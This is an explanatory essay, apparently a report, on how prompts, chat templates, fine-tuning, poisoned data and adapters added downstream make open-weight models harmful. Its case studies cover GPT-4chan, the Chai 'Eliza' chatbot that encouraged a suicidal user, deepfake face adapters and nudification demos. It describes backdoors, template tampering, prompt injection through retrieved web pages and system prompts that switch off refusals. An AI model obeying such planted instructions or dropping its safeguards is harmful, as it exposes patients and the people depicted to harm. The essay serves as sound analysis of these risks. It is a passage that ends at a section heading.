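# How prompts and training data added downstream make open-weight AI models harmful

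## How an open model becomes a product, and where harm can enter

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. In a language model, the weights are billions of numbers that a computer uses to continue a piece of text one fragment at a time. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are families of open-weight models. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface (an API). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open weights widen research and make the industry less centralised. They write that the same openness creates risks, because people can change the models however they like, run them unobserved and pass on copies that nobody can recall.

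Most users encounter an open-weight model only after someone has adapted it. The base model is the version the original developer released, with whatever safety training it had. Downstream developers then write instructions for it, train it further, repackage it or connect it to other software. If the finished product gives harmful answers, the cause may be one of these changes, the base model or a combination, and examining the finished product alone will not show which.

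### From download to launch

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. Its engineer would work with the same parts as any other team building on an open-weight model.

The engineer begins by choosing a model, whose developer has already decided what text to train it on and how much effort to spend teaching it to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, describes filtering hazardous biosecurity material out of the training text and then training the models to refuse requests for illicit advice. It also reports strong results on HealthBench, a test based on realistic health conversations, and warns that the models do not replace a medical professional. Other developers may skimp on safety training because they are in a hurry, or leave it out on purpose. The engineer may also download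 a copy that someone has tampered with. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* shows that altering 1.1% of a model's weights can plant false biomedical facts in it without hurting its performance on other biomedical tasks. A clinic that tried such a model on a few routine questions would probably not notice the change.

Large models are hard to run, so the engineer will probably use a compressed copy. The usual method is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer binary digits but loses some accuracy. OpenAI quantised its two gpt-oss models itself, and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. But Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, note that the big developers typically publish full-precision weights and that community members make the compressed files people run. The dominant format,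 GGUF, packs weights, settings and a formatting program into one file. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, held more than 1.8 million such files in April 2026.

Whoever uploads one of these files controls everything in it. Some uploaders remove the model's refusals and advertise this with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". A clinic might choose one of these models in good faith because its current bot refuses ordinary questions about overdoses. Other uploaders convert the model incorrectly. A malicious uploader can also secretly alter a file, and Fogel and colleagues found little to prevent this, because users treat a high download count as a sign of safety and nothing certifies that the bundled parts match the originals.

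One of those parts is the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model continues. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation lists three common roles: "system" for standing directions, "user" for the person typing and "assistant" for the model's replies. The template marks where each message begins and who wrote it. Two models fine-tuned from the same Mistral 7B use different marks, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Fogel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a mismatch between the training and deployment formats led models to comply with requests they would otherwise have refused. A careless engineer could cause that mismatch without knowing it. The template runs before the model processes a patient's message, so a tampered template can also add instructions that neither the clinic nor the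 patient sees. An operator who intends to misuse the model could edit the template in the same way.

The clinic then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, such as "You work for a family clinic. Do not diagnose." Many teams customize the model no further. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 14 of 20 deployed systems used off-the-shelf models that the team had not trained further. Models follow the system prompt because developers train them to. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to settle conflicts between instructions in a fixed order of priority: system message, developer, user, the model's own output, and tool results. An operator can therefore order the model to drop its cautions. An operator can also weaken them by accident. "Always give a direct answer and never send people elsewhere" sounds like good customer service, but a clinic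 chatbot that obeyed it would not send a patient with chest pain to the emergency department. An intruder with access to the server can replace the whole prompt in seconds.

If prompting is not enough, the engineer may turn to fine-tuning, the further training of a released model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Full fine-tuning changes the model's own weights. Methods that need less computing power, of which LoRA is the best known, freeze the base model and train a small file of extra weights, called an adapter, which the clinic loads on top. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that an adapter fits only the exact base version it was trained on, and that its behaviour on any other version is undefined. The clinic might also download a stranger's medical adapter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) counts this as a separate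 route of attack, since the attacker only has to publish the file and wait for someone to download it.

Li and colleagues separate two kinds of damage from fine-tuning. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger; otherwise the model works normally. Safety drift is a shift in the model's general policy that happens without a trigger, so that the model refuses too few harmful requests or too many harmless ones. Drift does not require bad data. In their tests, fine-tuning on wholly benign examples compromised the safety training of some models.

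The clinic could easily end up with two kinds of bad data, toxic and poisoned. Toxic data are training examples whose content is itself harmful, regardless of who chose them or why. Ten years of messages from a patients' forum, for example, will contain insults and miracle cures that nobody planted. Poisoned data are examples that someone planted to change how the resulting model behaves. A supplement company might slip two hundred polite answers into the same forum, each recommending its tablets to anyone who mentions tiredness. A filter for abusive language would catch much of the toxic material but none of these planted answers. The two categories can overlap, as when an attacker plants openly dangerous advice, but dealing with toxic data requires judging the content, while dealing with poisoned data requires checking where the examples came from.

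Last, the engineer connects the chatbot to the clinic's leaflets, to web search and to the appointment system. The clinic decides what to connect and with what permissions, but often cannot control what the connected sources contain. Retrieved text enters the model's input along with the instructions, and Fogel and colleagues point out that models cannot reliably tell the two apart. Someone who can edit a web page the chatbot reads can therefore try to steer it without access to the clinic's computers. Even without an attacker, an out-of-date leaflet on dosage can hurt a patient. A chatbot that can write to the booking system can cancel appointments as well as give bad advice. A manager who knowingly grants such access without a human check, to save staff time, has chosen to make the system more dangerous.

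Before launch, the clinic can still add filters that screen questions and answers. OpenAI warns that developers will sometimes need such extra safeguards to match the protections around its own hosted products. Developers might not repeat the safety training after fine-tuning. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) starts from the premise that organisations skip this step because of computing cost, release deadlines or undisclosed training recipes.

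### Who can watch and who can withdraw

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* describes the roles involved in turning an open model into a product. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang wrote it after a workshop in April 2024 for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Model providers train models and distribute the weights, as Meta does with Llama 3. Model adapters fine-tune a model for a particular purpose or make it run on other hardware; one of the report's examples is Meditron, a version of Llama fine-tuned for medicine. Hubs and hosting services, such as Hugging Face, make models available and sometimes run them for users. Application developers build the model into a product. The clinic is an application developer, and it also becomes an adapter when it starts fine-tuning. The volunteer who compressed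 the file is an adapter too.

Srikumar and colleagues stress that steps in the chain can repeat or happen in parallel, and that one organisation may fill several roles. They also ask policymakers to distinguish misuse, meaning deliberate wrongdoing such as stripping out safeguards, from reckless use, which stems from misguided or uninformed choices. A clinic with a badly worded prompt would be, at worst, a case of reckless use. The European Union has its own rules for dividing legal responsibility, which may not match these categories.

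What each party can see depends largely on where the model runs. A service that runs a model online can monitor its use and shut out abusers. According to the Partnership on AI, monitoring by the host may be infeasible once people download the model to their own machines. The clinic can read its own chatbot's logs, subject to patients' privacy, but the provider of the weights may never learn that the clinic is using the model.

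The developer of a closed model has more ways to limit harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists content filters, control over every point of access and the power to enforce a usage policy. The developer can also withdraw a model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. A more drastic case followed on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). By 1 July it had switched Fable 5 back on (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are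 back online after a two-week government standoff*). The drawback of such control is that every customer lost access at once. Closed models can also still become harmful downstream, because customers write prompts for them and some developers sell fine-tuning through an API.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall them. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o reversal with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled. OpenAI acknowledged at release that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around refusals, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

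Google's Gemma shows how little a partial withdrawal achieves. In late 2025 Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had fabricated criminal allegations against her. VentureBeat reported that the model remained available by API. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from the senator's office, objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. Blackburn was not a neutral party, and her letter also accuses Google of political bias, but her narrower point about copies is sound. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) documents how repackaged copies of a model persist across separate accounts and hubs after the original is gone. A provider can still slow the spread by halting downloads, or publish a safer successor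 and hope that people switch, but it cannot make anyone already running a copy replace it.

### What the base model can contribute

The provider's influence mostly ends at release, so the model's state at that point matters a good deal. A base model can contribute to later harm through its capability, weak safeguards or hidden faults.

Capability is what a model can do when its refusals are removed. If the model has learned which common medicines are lethal together, a prompt that stops it from refusing will expose that knowledge, not create it. Otherwise, the same prompt will produce confident nonsense, which is dangerous to a patient in a different way. Measuring capability means testing the model with its refusals removed, and for current open models this requires separate evidence.

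A model with weak safeguards is too willing to comply with harmful requests. The refusal rate measures this willingness as the share of harmful requests that the model declines before anyone downstream changes it. A low rate indicates that the provider is responsible for the weakness. The provider may also be responsible if a high rate collapses after a slight change, though no provider can build refusals that survive every alteration. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so resistance to tampering can at best make removing them laborious.

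Hidden faults are harder to find because a backdoored model, or one with a few false facts planted in it, can have a normal refusal rate and normal scores on medical exams. The provider may have unknowingly inherited the fault from a dataset or an earlier model. A downstream developer who then fine-tunes the model in good faith passes the fault on and may well be blamed for it.

### Changing one layer at a time

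The basic way to tell these contributions apart is to change one layer, hold the rest fixed and compare the results. Open-weight models suit this test because the original model generally stays available as a reference. The comparison must use the same harmful requests, settings and method of judging answers. Otherwise, a change in one of these could look like an effect of the adaptation.

In a hypothetical test with made-up numbers, the clinic's engineer sends 100 harmful requests to four versions of the chatbot and counts how many each one answers.

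| | Original weights | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system prompt | 5 | 30 |
| Unsafe system prompt | 40 | 85 |

The original model answers 5 of 100 requests, a refusal rate of 95%. The unsafe prompt alone raises the count to 40, an effect of 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning alone raises it to 30, an effect of 25 points. If the two effects only added up, the version with both changes would answer 5 + 35 + 25 = 65 requests. It answers 85, so the joint effect is 80 points, of which 85 − 65 = 20 come from the interaction between the two changes.

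Those 20 points don't come from any single layer, so the effect attributed to the prompt depends on whether it is added before or after fine-tuning. The unsafe prompt adds 35 points to the original model and 55 to one that has already been fine-tuned. A prompt writer who tested only on the original model would have had no warning of the larger effect.

With only 100 requests for each version, chance alone could move the estimated surplus of 20 points by about 15 points in either direction (treating the four counts as independent samples), so a careful tester would want more requests. The size of the surplus also depends on the scale. Statisticians often work with odds, the ratio of answered to refused requests, and combine effects by multiplying them instead of adding them as percentage points. For the two separate changes, this method predicts about 84 answers, close to the 85 in the table,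 so the surplus almost disappears. Percentage points show how many requests the model actually answers, which is what matters to a patient, but a surplus in points does not prove that the two changes interact inside the model in some special way.

A real medical study comes close to this design. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave hospital patients' notes to several models. They recorded what each model recommended when unaltered, under a malicious prompt, and after fine-tuning on clean or poisoned data. The poisoned data consisted of question-and-answer pairs with deliberately wrong or harmful answers. The results for the open model Llama-3.3 70B were as follows.

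| Version of Llama-3.3 70B | Recommends vaccination | Recommends a dangerous drug combination |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.5% | 3.0% |
| Malicious prompt only | 2.5% | 86.0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 100.0% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 12.9% | 94.5% |

Either the malicious prompt or the poisoned fine-tuning was enough to reverse the model's advice. Including a model fine-tuned on clean data separates the effect of the poison from the effect of fine-tuning. Without it, the results for the older Llama-2 70B would have been badly misleading. That model recommended vaccination in 8% of cases before any change and in 2.5% after poisoned fine-tuning, which looks like a small loss. But fine-tuning on clean data raised the figure to 87%, so the poison lowered it by 84 points relative to clean fine-tuning. These percentages measure how often the model recommended vaccination,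 so they are only loosely attack results. Strictly, the attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears, and Yang and colleagues counted only cases where the attack changed a previously sound answer. Their main comparison also includes no model with both the malicious prompt and the poisoned weights, so it gives no figure for the combination.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) tested the two layers together by running an original model and its fine-tuned version under each of three system-prompt settings. In the original model, a prompt written to improve refusals raised the refusal rate for unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but it also raised the rate for safe requests from 13.2% to 24.0%. A test made up only of harmful requests would have missed the second increase.

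The main finding of *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) is that a fine-tuned model's safety depends on the combination of the prompt used in training and the prompt used afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on school mathematics problems with various prompt templates, the fixed wording placed around each question, and then tested it with the same template or a different one. Safety fell when the template stayed the same. In many cases switching templates reduced the loss, notably when the researchers left a safety prompt out during training and added it only afterwards. Testing these models under one prompt would therefore have revealed rather little about their safety under another.

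The test will not detect a backdoor unless the requests happen to contain its trigger. If one of two versions of the clinic's chatbot had a planted behaviour, both could still refuse the same 95 requests out of 100, and the test would show no difference between them.

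## Harm from real adapted systems: chatbots built on GPT-J and image generators built on Stable Diffusion

Nobody ran a controlled comparison of the kind just described before the systems in this section reached the public. The evidence of what the base models would have done is scattered across developers' documents, companies' own experiments and journalists' tests.

Both chatbots were built on GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. The model is small and weak by current standards, and both cases are in the past. EleutherAI trained it only to predict the next fragment of text, using the Pile, a large collection known to contain profanity and abrasive language. On Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B* page, the developers caution that the model may produce offensive text without warning, that it is not in itself a product, and that nobody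 should deploy it without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation. GPT-J never learned to refuse anything, so the downstream developers had no refusals to remove. To judge the effect of their changes, it is more useful to compare how readily the model produced harmful text before and after them.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are common. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues had publicly released three and a half years of the board's posts with *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), and had scored almost all of them with Google's Perspective API, which rates how rude or inflammatory a text is. The Next Web put the total at more than 134.5 million posts. According to Kilcher's model card, *GPT-4chan*,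 he trained the model on them in a single pass. Kilcher knew what the posts contained and wanted a model that wrote the same way, so the data were toxic without anyone having poisoned them.

He then connected the model to bots that posted on /pol/ as if they were people. The bots made more than 30,000 posts over a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI. On 3 June 2022 Kilcher released a video about the project, along with the trained model, a website for trying it and code for running it on a server, but he did not release the bot software.

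Kilcher did not publish a measurement of how much more toxic the model had become. His model card compares it with GPT-J on general language benchmarks and gives only indirect evidence about toxicity. He suggests detecting toxic text by comparing the probabilities the two models assign to a sentence, and reports promising early results. Those results would make sense if fine-tuning had raised the probability of toxic sentences more than that of harmless ones, but they don't show how large the change was.

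In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Decision to Post*, opened by the user KCramer, one visitor described an informal test of the public demo. The visitor entered four harmless tweets, and three of the replies were offensive. The reply to a sentence about climate change was an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Four trials are very few, and nobody in the discussion ran GPT-J, the original model, on the same tweets. Still, it is hard to believe that GPT-J would have given offensive replies to three of the four.

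A later remake, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, does have before-and-after scores. It is Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B with further training on a cleaned version of the same posts. On CrowS-Pairs, which tests how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, the rate rose from 66.5% to 68.9%. Accuracy on BBQ, another bias test, fell from 49.3% to 47.5%. These changes are small, but neither test measures what the model writes in open-ended use, so the scores may badly understate the difference a reader would notice.

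Kilcher defended the project partly by noting that GPT-4chan beat GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov shows that this means little, because all of the models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. A model that had forgotten some misconceptions and answered more randomly would therefore score higher. The remake's TruthfulQA score instead dropped from 56.3 to 48.5.

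In his main defence, he asked critics to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words did not. He had a point about capability, since GPT-J continues whatever text it receives and would probably have produced hateful replies to a hateful thread. But fine-tuning made hostile replies far easier to get, apparently even from a harmless opening, and reproduced the board's style closely enough to confuse its users for a while. As Kurenkov argues, anyone who wanted a hate-speech bot could now skip the fine-tuning.

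But the 30,000 posts also required bot software and a decision to use it on people who had not agreed to take part, and Kilcher alone made that decision. He told The Verge that it was a prank and that people on /pol/ expect bots and foul language. Most regular users probably do, but that doesn't answer critics who worried about teenagers reading the board or about what other people would do with the model. According to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford led a public statement condemning the deployment, and hundreds of researchers and developers signed it.

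Hugging Face was slow to act, although Kilcher had contacted its staff a few weeks before the release. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first kept the model available, provided that Kilcher included clear warnings and the page's demo stayed off. Critics replied that the demo was the lesser danger, since anyone could still download the model and automate it. The company then hurriedly added a feature that required people to request access, and soon afterwards disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. In a second discussion, *Conditions for availability*, a staff member wrote that the company should have asked Kilcher to delay the release.

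### Chai and Eliza

In late March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties, whom it called Pierre. For six weeks he had been talking to Eliza, a character on the app Chai, often about his fears over climate change. The app recommended Eliza by default, according to Document Journal (2023). La Libre's reporters read the chat logs. According to The Markup's (2023) account of them, Pierre came to believe that Eliza and AI could solve the climate crisis, and towards the end he suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged him and said they would live together "as one person, in paradise".

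The chatbot was built on GPT-J. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) mentions GPT-J in the text, but its headline wrongly names ChatGPT. Chai Research, the company behind the app, described how it had adapted GPT-J in two papers that appeared within weeks of the death becoming public.

The first change to GPT-J was to fine-tune its weights on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, 2023). The paper links to a copy of the model in another user's Hugging Face account, so a third party may have done some of this fine-tuning.

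The characters came from prompts. Irvine and colleagues define a character as a chatbot "prompted to respond as a specific character in a specific context", so Eliza and the app's other personalities could run on the same weights. GPT-J had no safety training for a persona prompt to override. The prompt established whose lines the model would predict, and a devoted companion in a story may well promise someone paradise. Chai's papers describe characters in general but don't include Eliza's prompt, so they don't show how much its wording affected the replies.

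Chai added the tuning for engagement on top of both. It used the app's own conversations to train a second, much smaller model, called a reward model, to estimate whether a reply would keep the user talking. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user sent at least two more messages and did not ask for a different reply. When a user wrote something, GPT-J drafted four answers, the reward model scored them, and the app showed only the highest-scoring one. In a 30-day trial with new users, this raised the number still using the app on day 30 by about 30% compared with the same chatbot without the reward model. With more training data, conversations became roughly 50% longer.

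That score does not measure whether a reply is good for the user. A distressed person who keeps typing counts as a success, just like someone enjoying a detective story. The effect on the share of harmful replies depends on which drafts the reward model scores highest. Suppose, for illustration, that each GPT-J draft in some conversation independently had a 5% chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one of four drafts is harmful would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. A reward model that always scored harmful drafts above harmless ones would raise the share of harmful replies from 5% to 18.5%. One that always scored them lower would select a harmful reply only when all four drafts were harmful, which would happen less than once in 100,000 times. Chai's paper does not report whether its reward model tended to score harmful drafts higher or lower.

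Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) did measure safety in the second paper, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*. They gave new users one of five versions of the chatbot and scored 10,000 replies from each version with an automatic classifier. They also counted how many users came back after 30 days.

| Version of GPT-J | Safety score | Users returning after 30 days, relative to first version |
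|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on literature | 50.5% | – |
| Also fine-tuned on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then on users' edits, unsafe ones removed | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Then on all users' edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Trained on all edits, with a moderation filter | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The edits are corrections that users made to the chatbot's replies. The starting model scored 60.0%. Training it on the filtered edits raised the score to 70.2%, while training it on all the edits lowered the score to 45.7%. This 24.5-point gap comes almost entirely from the choice of data, though the unfiltered set was also larger. Training on the unfiltered edits brought back more users than training on the filtered ones, which gives a company that depends on returning users a reason not to filter. But the version with the moderation filter brought back the most users, so Chai also had a commercial reason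 to moderate.

These scores have little to do with what happened to Pierre. Lu and colleagues filtered the edits with an OpenAI moderation tool, and the categories they list are hate, sexual content and violence, not self-harm. Their scoring model, toxic-bert, is designed to detect abusive comments, and an affectionate invitation to die may contain no abusive language. They also didn't test the unmodified GPT-J, so the table doesn't show the total effect of Chai's changes.

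After Pierre's widow contacted the company, it told La Libre it was working to improve safety. The app began answering expressions of suicidal thoughts with a message pointing to prevention services, according to DailyO, an Indian news site. Vice journalists who tried the app for *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) still got it to describe methods of suicide "with very little prompting". By June, Chai had published *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), which makes content safeguarding one of three principles. Publishing this commitment doesn't show how often the app still gave dangerous answers.

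Pierre's widow believes that he would still be alive without the chatbot, and DailyO reports that his psychiatrist agreed. Their judgement deserves weight because they knew him, but it cannot settle the cause. His severe anxiety about the climate had begun about two years earlier, and nobody can know how those six weeks would have gone without Eliza. The logs support the narrower but still serious conclusion that the product encouraged a suicidal man when it should have directed him to help.

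Dividing the blame between GPT-J and Chai's changes is even harder, because Chai was testing several versions on separate groups of users and the public accounts do not identify the one Pierre used. A researcher with the logs could feed the same messages to the unmodified GPT-J and to each of Chai's versions and compare the replies. Without that test I can only guess, but the developers' warnings make it likely that GPT-J would sometimes have encouraged him too. Chai made the model a devoted companion on a phone app and selected each reply from four drafts to keep him talking. EleutherAI had advised developers to have a person check or filter the output, and Chai was responsible for deciding that a model with those warnings was ready for the public.

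### How an adapter learns a face

With image models, the new training data can be photographs of one particular person. The main base models here are Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, and Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Both are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove it using the captions as a guide. Once trained, the model can generate a new picture from pure noise and a new caption.

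Someone making a face adapter repeats this process with photographs of one person, captioned with a name. The usual method is LoRA, as with language models. Each layer that the adapter changes has a large grid of numbers, W, in the base model. The adapter adds the product of two thin grids, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 3,000 by 3,000, it contains nine million numbers. If B is 3,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 3,000, together they contain 96,000, about 1% as many. Training adjusts only B and A, until using the name in a prompt reliably produces that person's face.

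A few photographs are enough to train the adapter because the base model has already learned how faces look from different angles and in different light. The adapter has to store only what distinguishes this person's face from others. Once the adapter is loaded, a user can combine the person's name with anything else the model can draw. If the model can draw naked bodies, it can now draw this person naked, even though none of the photographs showed them naked.

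In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute set out to count such adapters and other "deepfake" models, meaning models made to depict identifiable people. They found makers who reported using as few as 20 pictures to train a model, and a tutorial that advertised training in 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

The researchers first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of these models, 80% were LoRA adapters, and a single user had uploaded 975. Some of the people depicted were not very famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women.

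Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out rarely used ones. They read each model's name and description to judge whether it was meant to depict a real person.

| Base model | Deepfake variants on Hugging Face | Deepfake variants on Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 | 799 of 7,119 |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 | 1,085 of 3,072 |

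About 96% of these depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that any of them had consented. The higher share for Flux suggests that a better and more easily adapted base model attracted this use. Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai also rose sharply in the month Flux came out.

These counts can't be used to work out how many sexual images people made, because a model downloaded once can produce any number of images. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images themselves and relied on what uploaders wrote. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude", but Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. Some descriptions still mentioned that the training images were pornographic. The study also left out models that people kept on their own machines or shared privately.

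### What the image model already knew

Responsibility for a sexual deepfake is therefore shared differently than responsibility for GPT-4chan. Without an adapter, a base model prompted with a little-known woman's name would most likely draw a stranger. The adapter's maker supplies her likeness, and the ability to draw a naked body has to come from the base model.

Some of that ability comes from the original developers. Hawkins and colleagues cite research by Hao and colleagues, who found that image models sexualise people they depict as women more often than people they depict as men. Sexual pictures in the training data may be the reason. If a developer removed such pictures before training, face adapters would have less of this ability to draw on. Anyone could still add it back by fine-tuning on pornography, but more of the blame would then fall on whoever did the fine-tuning.

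Newer image-editing models don't need a face adapter, because the user uploads a photograph and asks for changes. In July 2026, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the non-profit AI Forensics, tested the models behind the most prominent editing demos on Hugging Face. The auditors gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to undress her, and seven of the nine complied. The auditors did not try to get around safeguards, so any protection those seven had failed against the most obvious misuse. They also did not compare each model with an earlier version, so the result does not show whether the weakness was in the original release or was introduced later.

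Most of the people who built the demos also apparently left out protections they could have added. Bouchaud and Semenzin had a language model read the source code of popular demos that produce images or video, and found that only 3% checked the output. Most of those used a safety checker that Stable Diffusion's developer supplied with the model to block explicit images.

The auditors put up their own editing demos to learn what people wanted from such tools. The demos recorded requests and returned only an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests. A language model classified 73% as sexual, and 83% of those were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. About 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests concerned someone recognisable, so counts of celebrity adapters miss most of the people at risk. The auditors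 could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people, and visitors to a free, anonymous demo may not resemble Hugging Face's users in general.

### What hosts and lawmakers have done

Civitai eventually banned models of real people, under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that users had then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. When journalists at the AI policy publication Transformer sent it a list of offending models that month, Hugging Face removed some, left others up, and did not ban the uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

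A year later, little had changed. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, from June 2026, describes one user with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. The filenames showed that the adapters were meant for a model used mainly to generate pornography. The fake nudes therefore depend on at least two downstream contributions, an adapter for the likeness and a model suited to pornography, which could have been made by people who never met. None of the files had an age restriction. Hugging Face did not respond to Transformer's request for comment before publication.

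Hosts have more power over demos that run on their own service than over copies on private computers. Anyone can repost a deleted adapter, as people do with language models whose refusals have been removed. But the demos in the AI Forensics audit run on Hugging Face's service, so Hugging Face could check every image before showing it. On 5 August 2026, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically finds demos that can undress people in images. Civitai's record also suggests that enforcement works when a host tries. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, which the site strictly prohibited. There were tens of thousands of celebrity models, which its rules then tolerated.

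Politicians have started asking why Hugging Face does not do more. In a letter dated 30 July 2026 and published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), the sender asked Delangue what immediate and long-term steps the company would take against sexual deepfakes of women and children.

Laws have mostly covered non-consensual sexual images rather than the tools used to make them. When Transformer published its June report, sharing these images was illegal in both the United States and the United Kingdom, and making them was illegal in the United Kingdom and some American states. Neither country had a ban in force on distributing adapters designed to make such images, though the United Kingdom had passed one that was awaiting implementation.

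The European Union went further on 16 June 2026, when the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to create non-consensual intimate images or lack reasonable safeguards against making them. Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote in July that the ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026 but still needed formal adoption by the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote. The safeguards clause could cover general image editors not designed for abuse, including ones that undress a person in response to a single plain request.

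## System prompts that switch off safeguards: the exposed Ollama servers

Kilcher and Chai both trained GPT-J further to make it behave as they wanted. When a developer has trained a newer model to follow instructions, an operator can often change its behaviour a great deal with a few sentences in the system prompt. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published a study of open-weight models that people run on their own servers. Some of those servers had system prompts written to switch off the model's safeguards.

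### How a system prompt reaches the model

The servers in the study ran Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. An operator customises a model by writing a short text file. In the example in Ollama's *Modelfile Reference*, one line specifies the base model, Llama 3.2, and another contains the system prompt, an instruction to act as Mario from the video game. The chat template then places this prompt, labelled as a system prompt, before the user's message in the text that the model continues.

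The model obeys the first part of that string because it was trained to, and nothing in the software forces it to. Once a model has learned to continue text, its developer trains it on sample conversations in which the replies follow the system message, even when the user asks for something the message rules out. The model learns to give extra weight to whatever is between the system markers. It learns to refuse dangerous requests in much the same way, so a system prompt that orders it to answer everything conflicts with that training. Whether the model then refuses depends on the model, the wording and the request.

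An operator can also use the system prompt to strengthen refusals. *Self-Guard* (2026), a defence for models that reason in writing before they answer, starts by putting a reminder to behave responsibly in both the system prompt and the user's message. The reminder is meant to make the model consider, during its reasoning, whether the request is harmful.

SentinelOne's report on the study, *Silent Brothers*, points out that self-hosted models largely escape the monitoring and enforcement that a hosted service applies on top of the operator's prompt. A customer who prompted a hosted model to write phishing emails might get the emails and then lose the account, but someone using a private server has no account to lose. gpt-oss gives top priority to the system message, which also favours the operator, because whoever hosts the model writes that message. The developer's only remaining influence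 is the training in the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from an open model. Writing a system prompt takes hardly any skill, so incentive matters more for this kind of change.

### What the scan found

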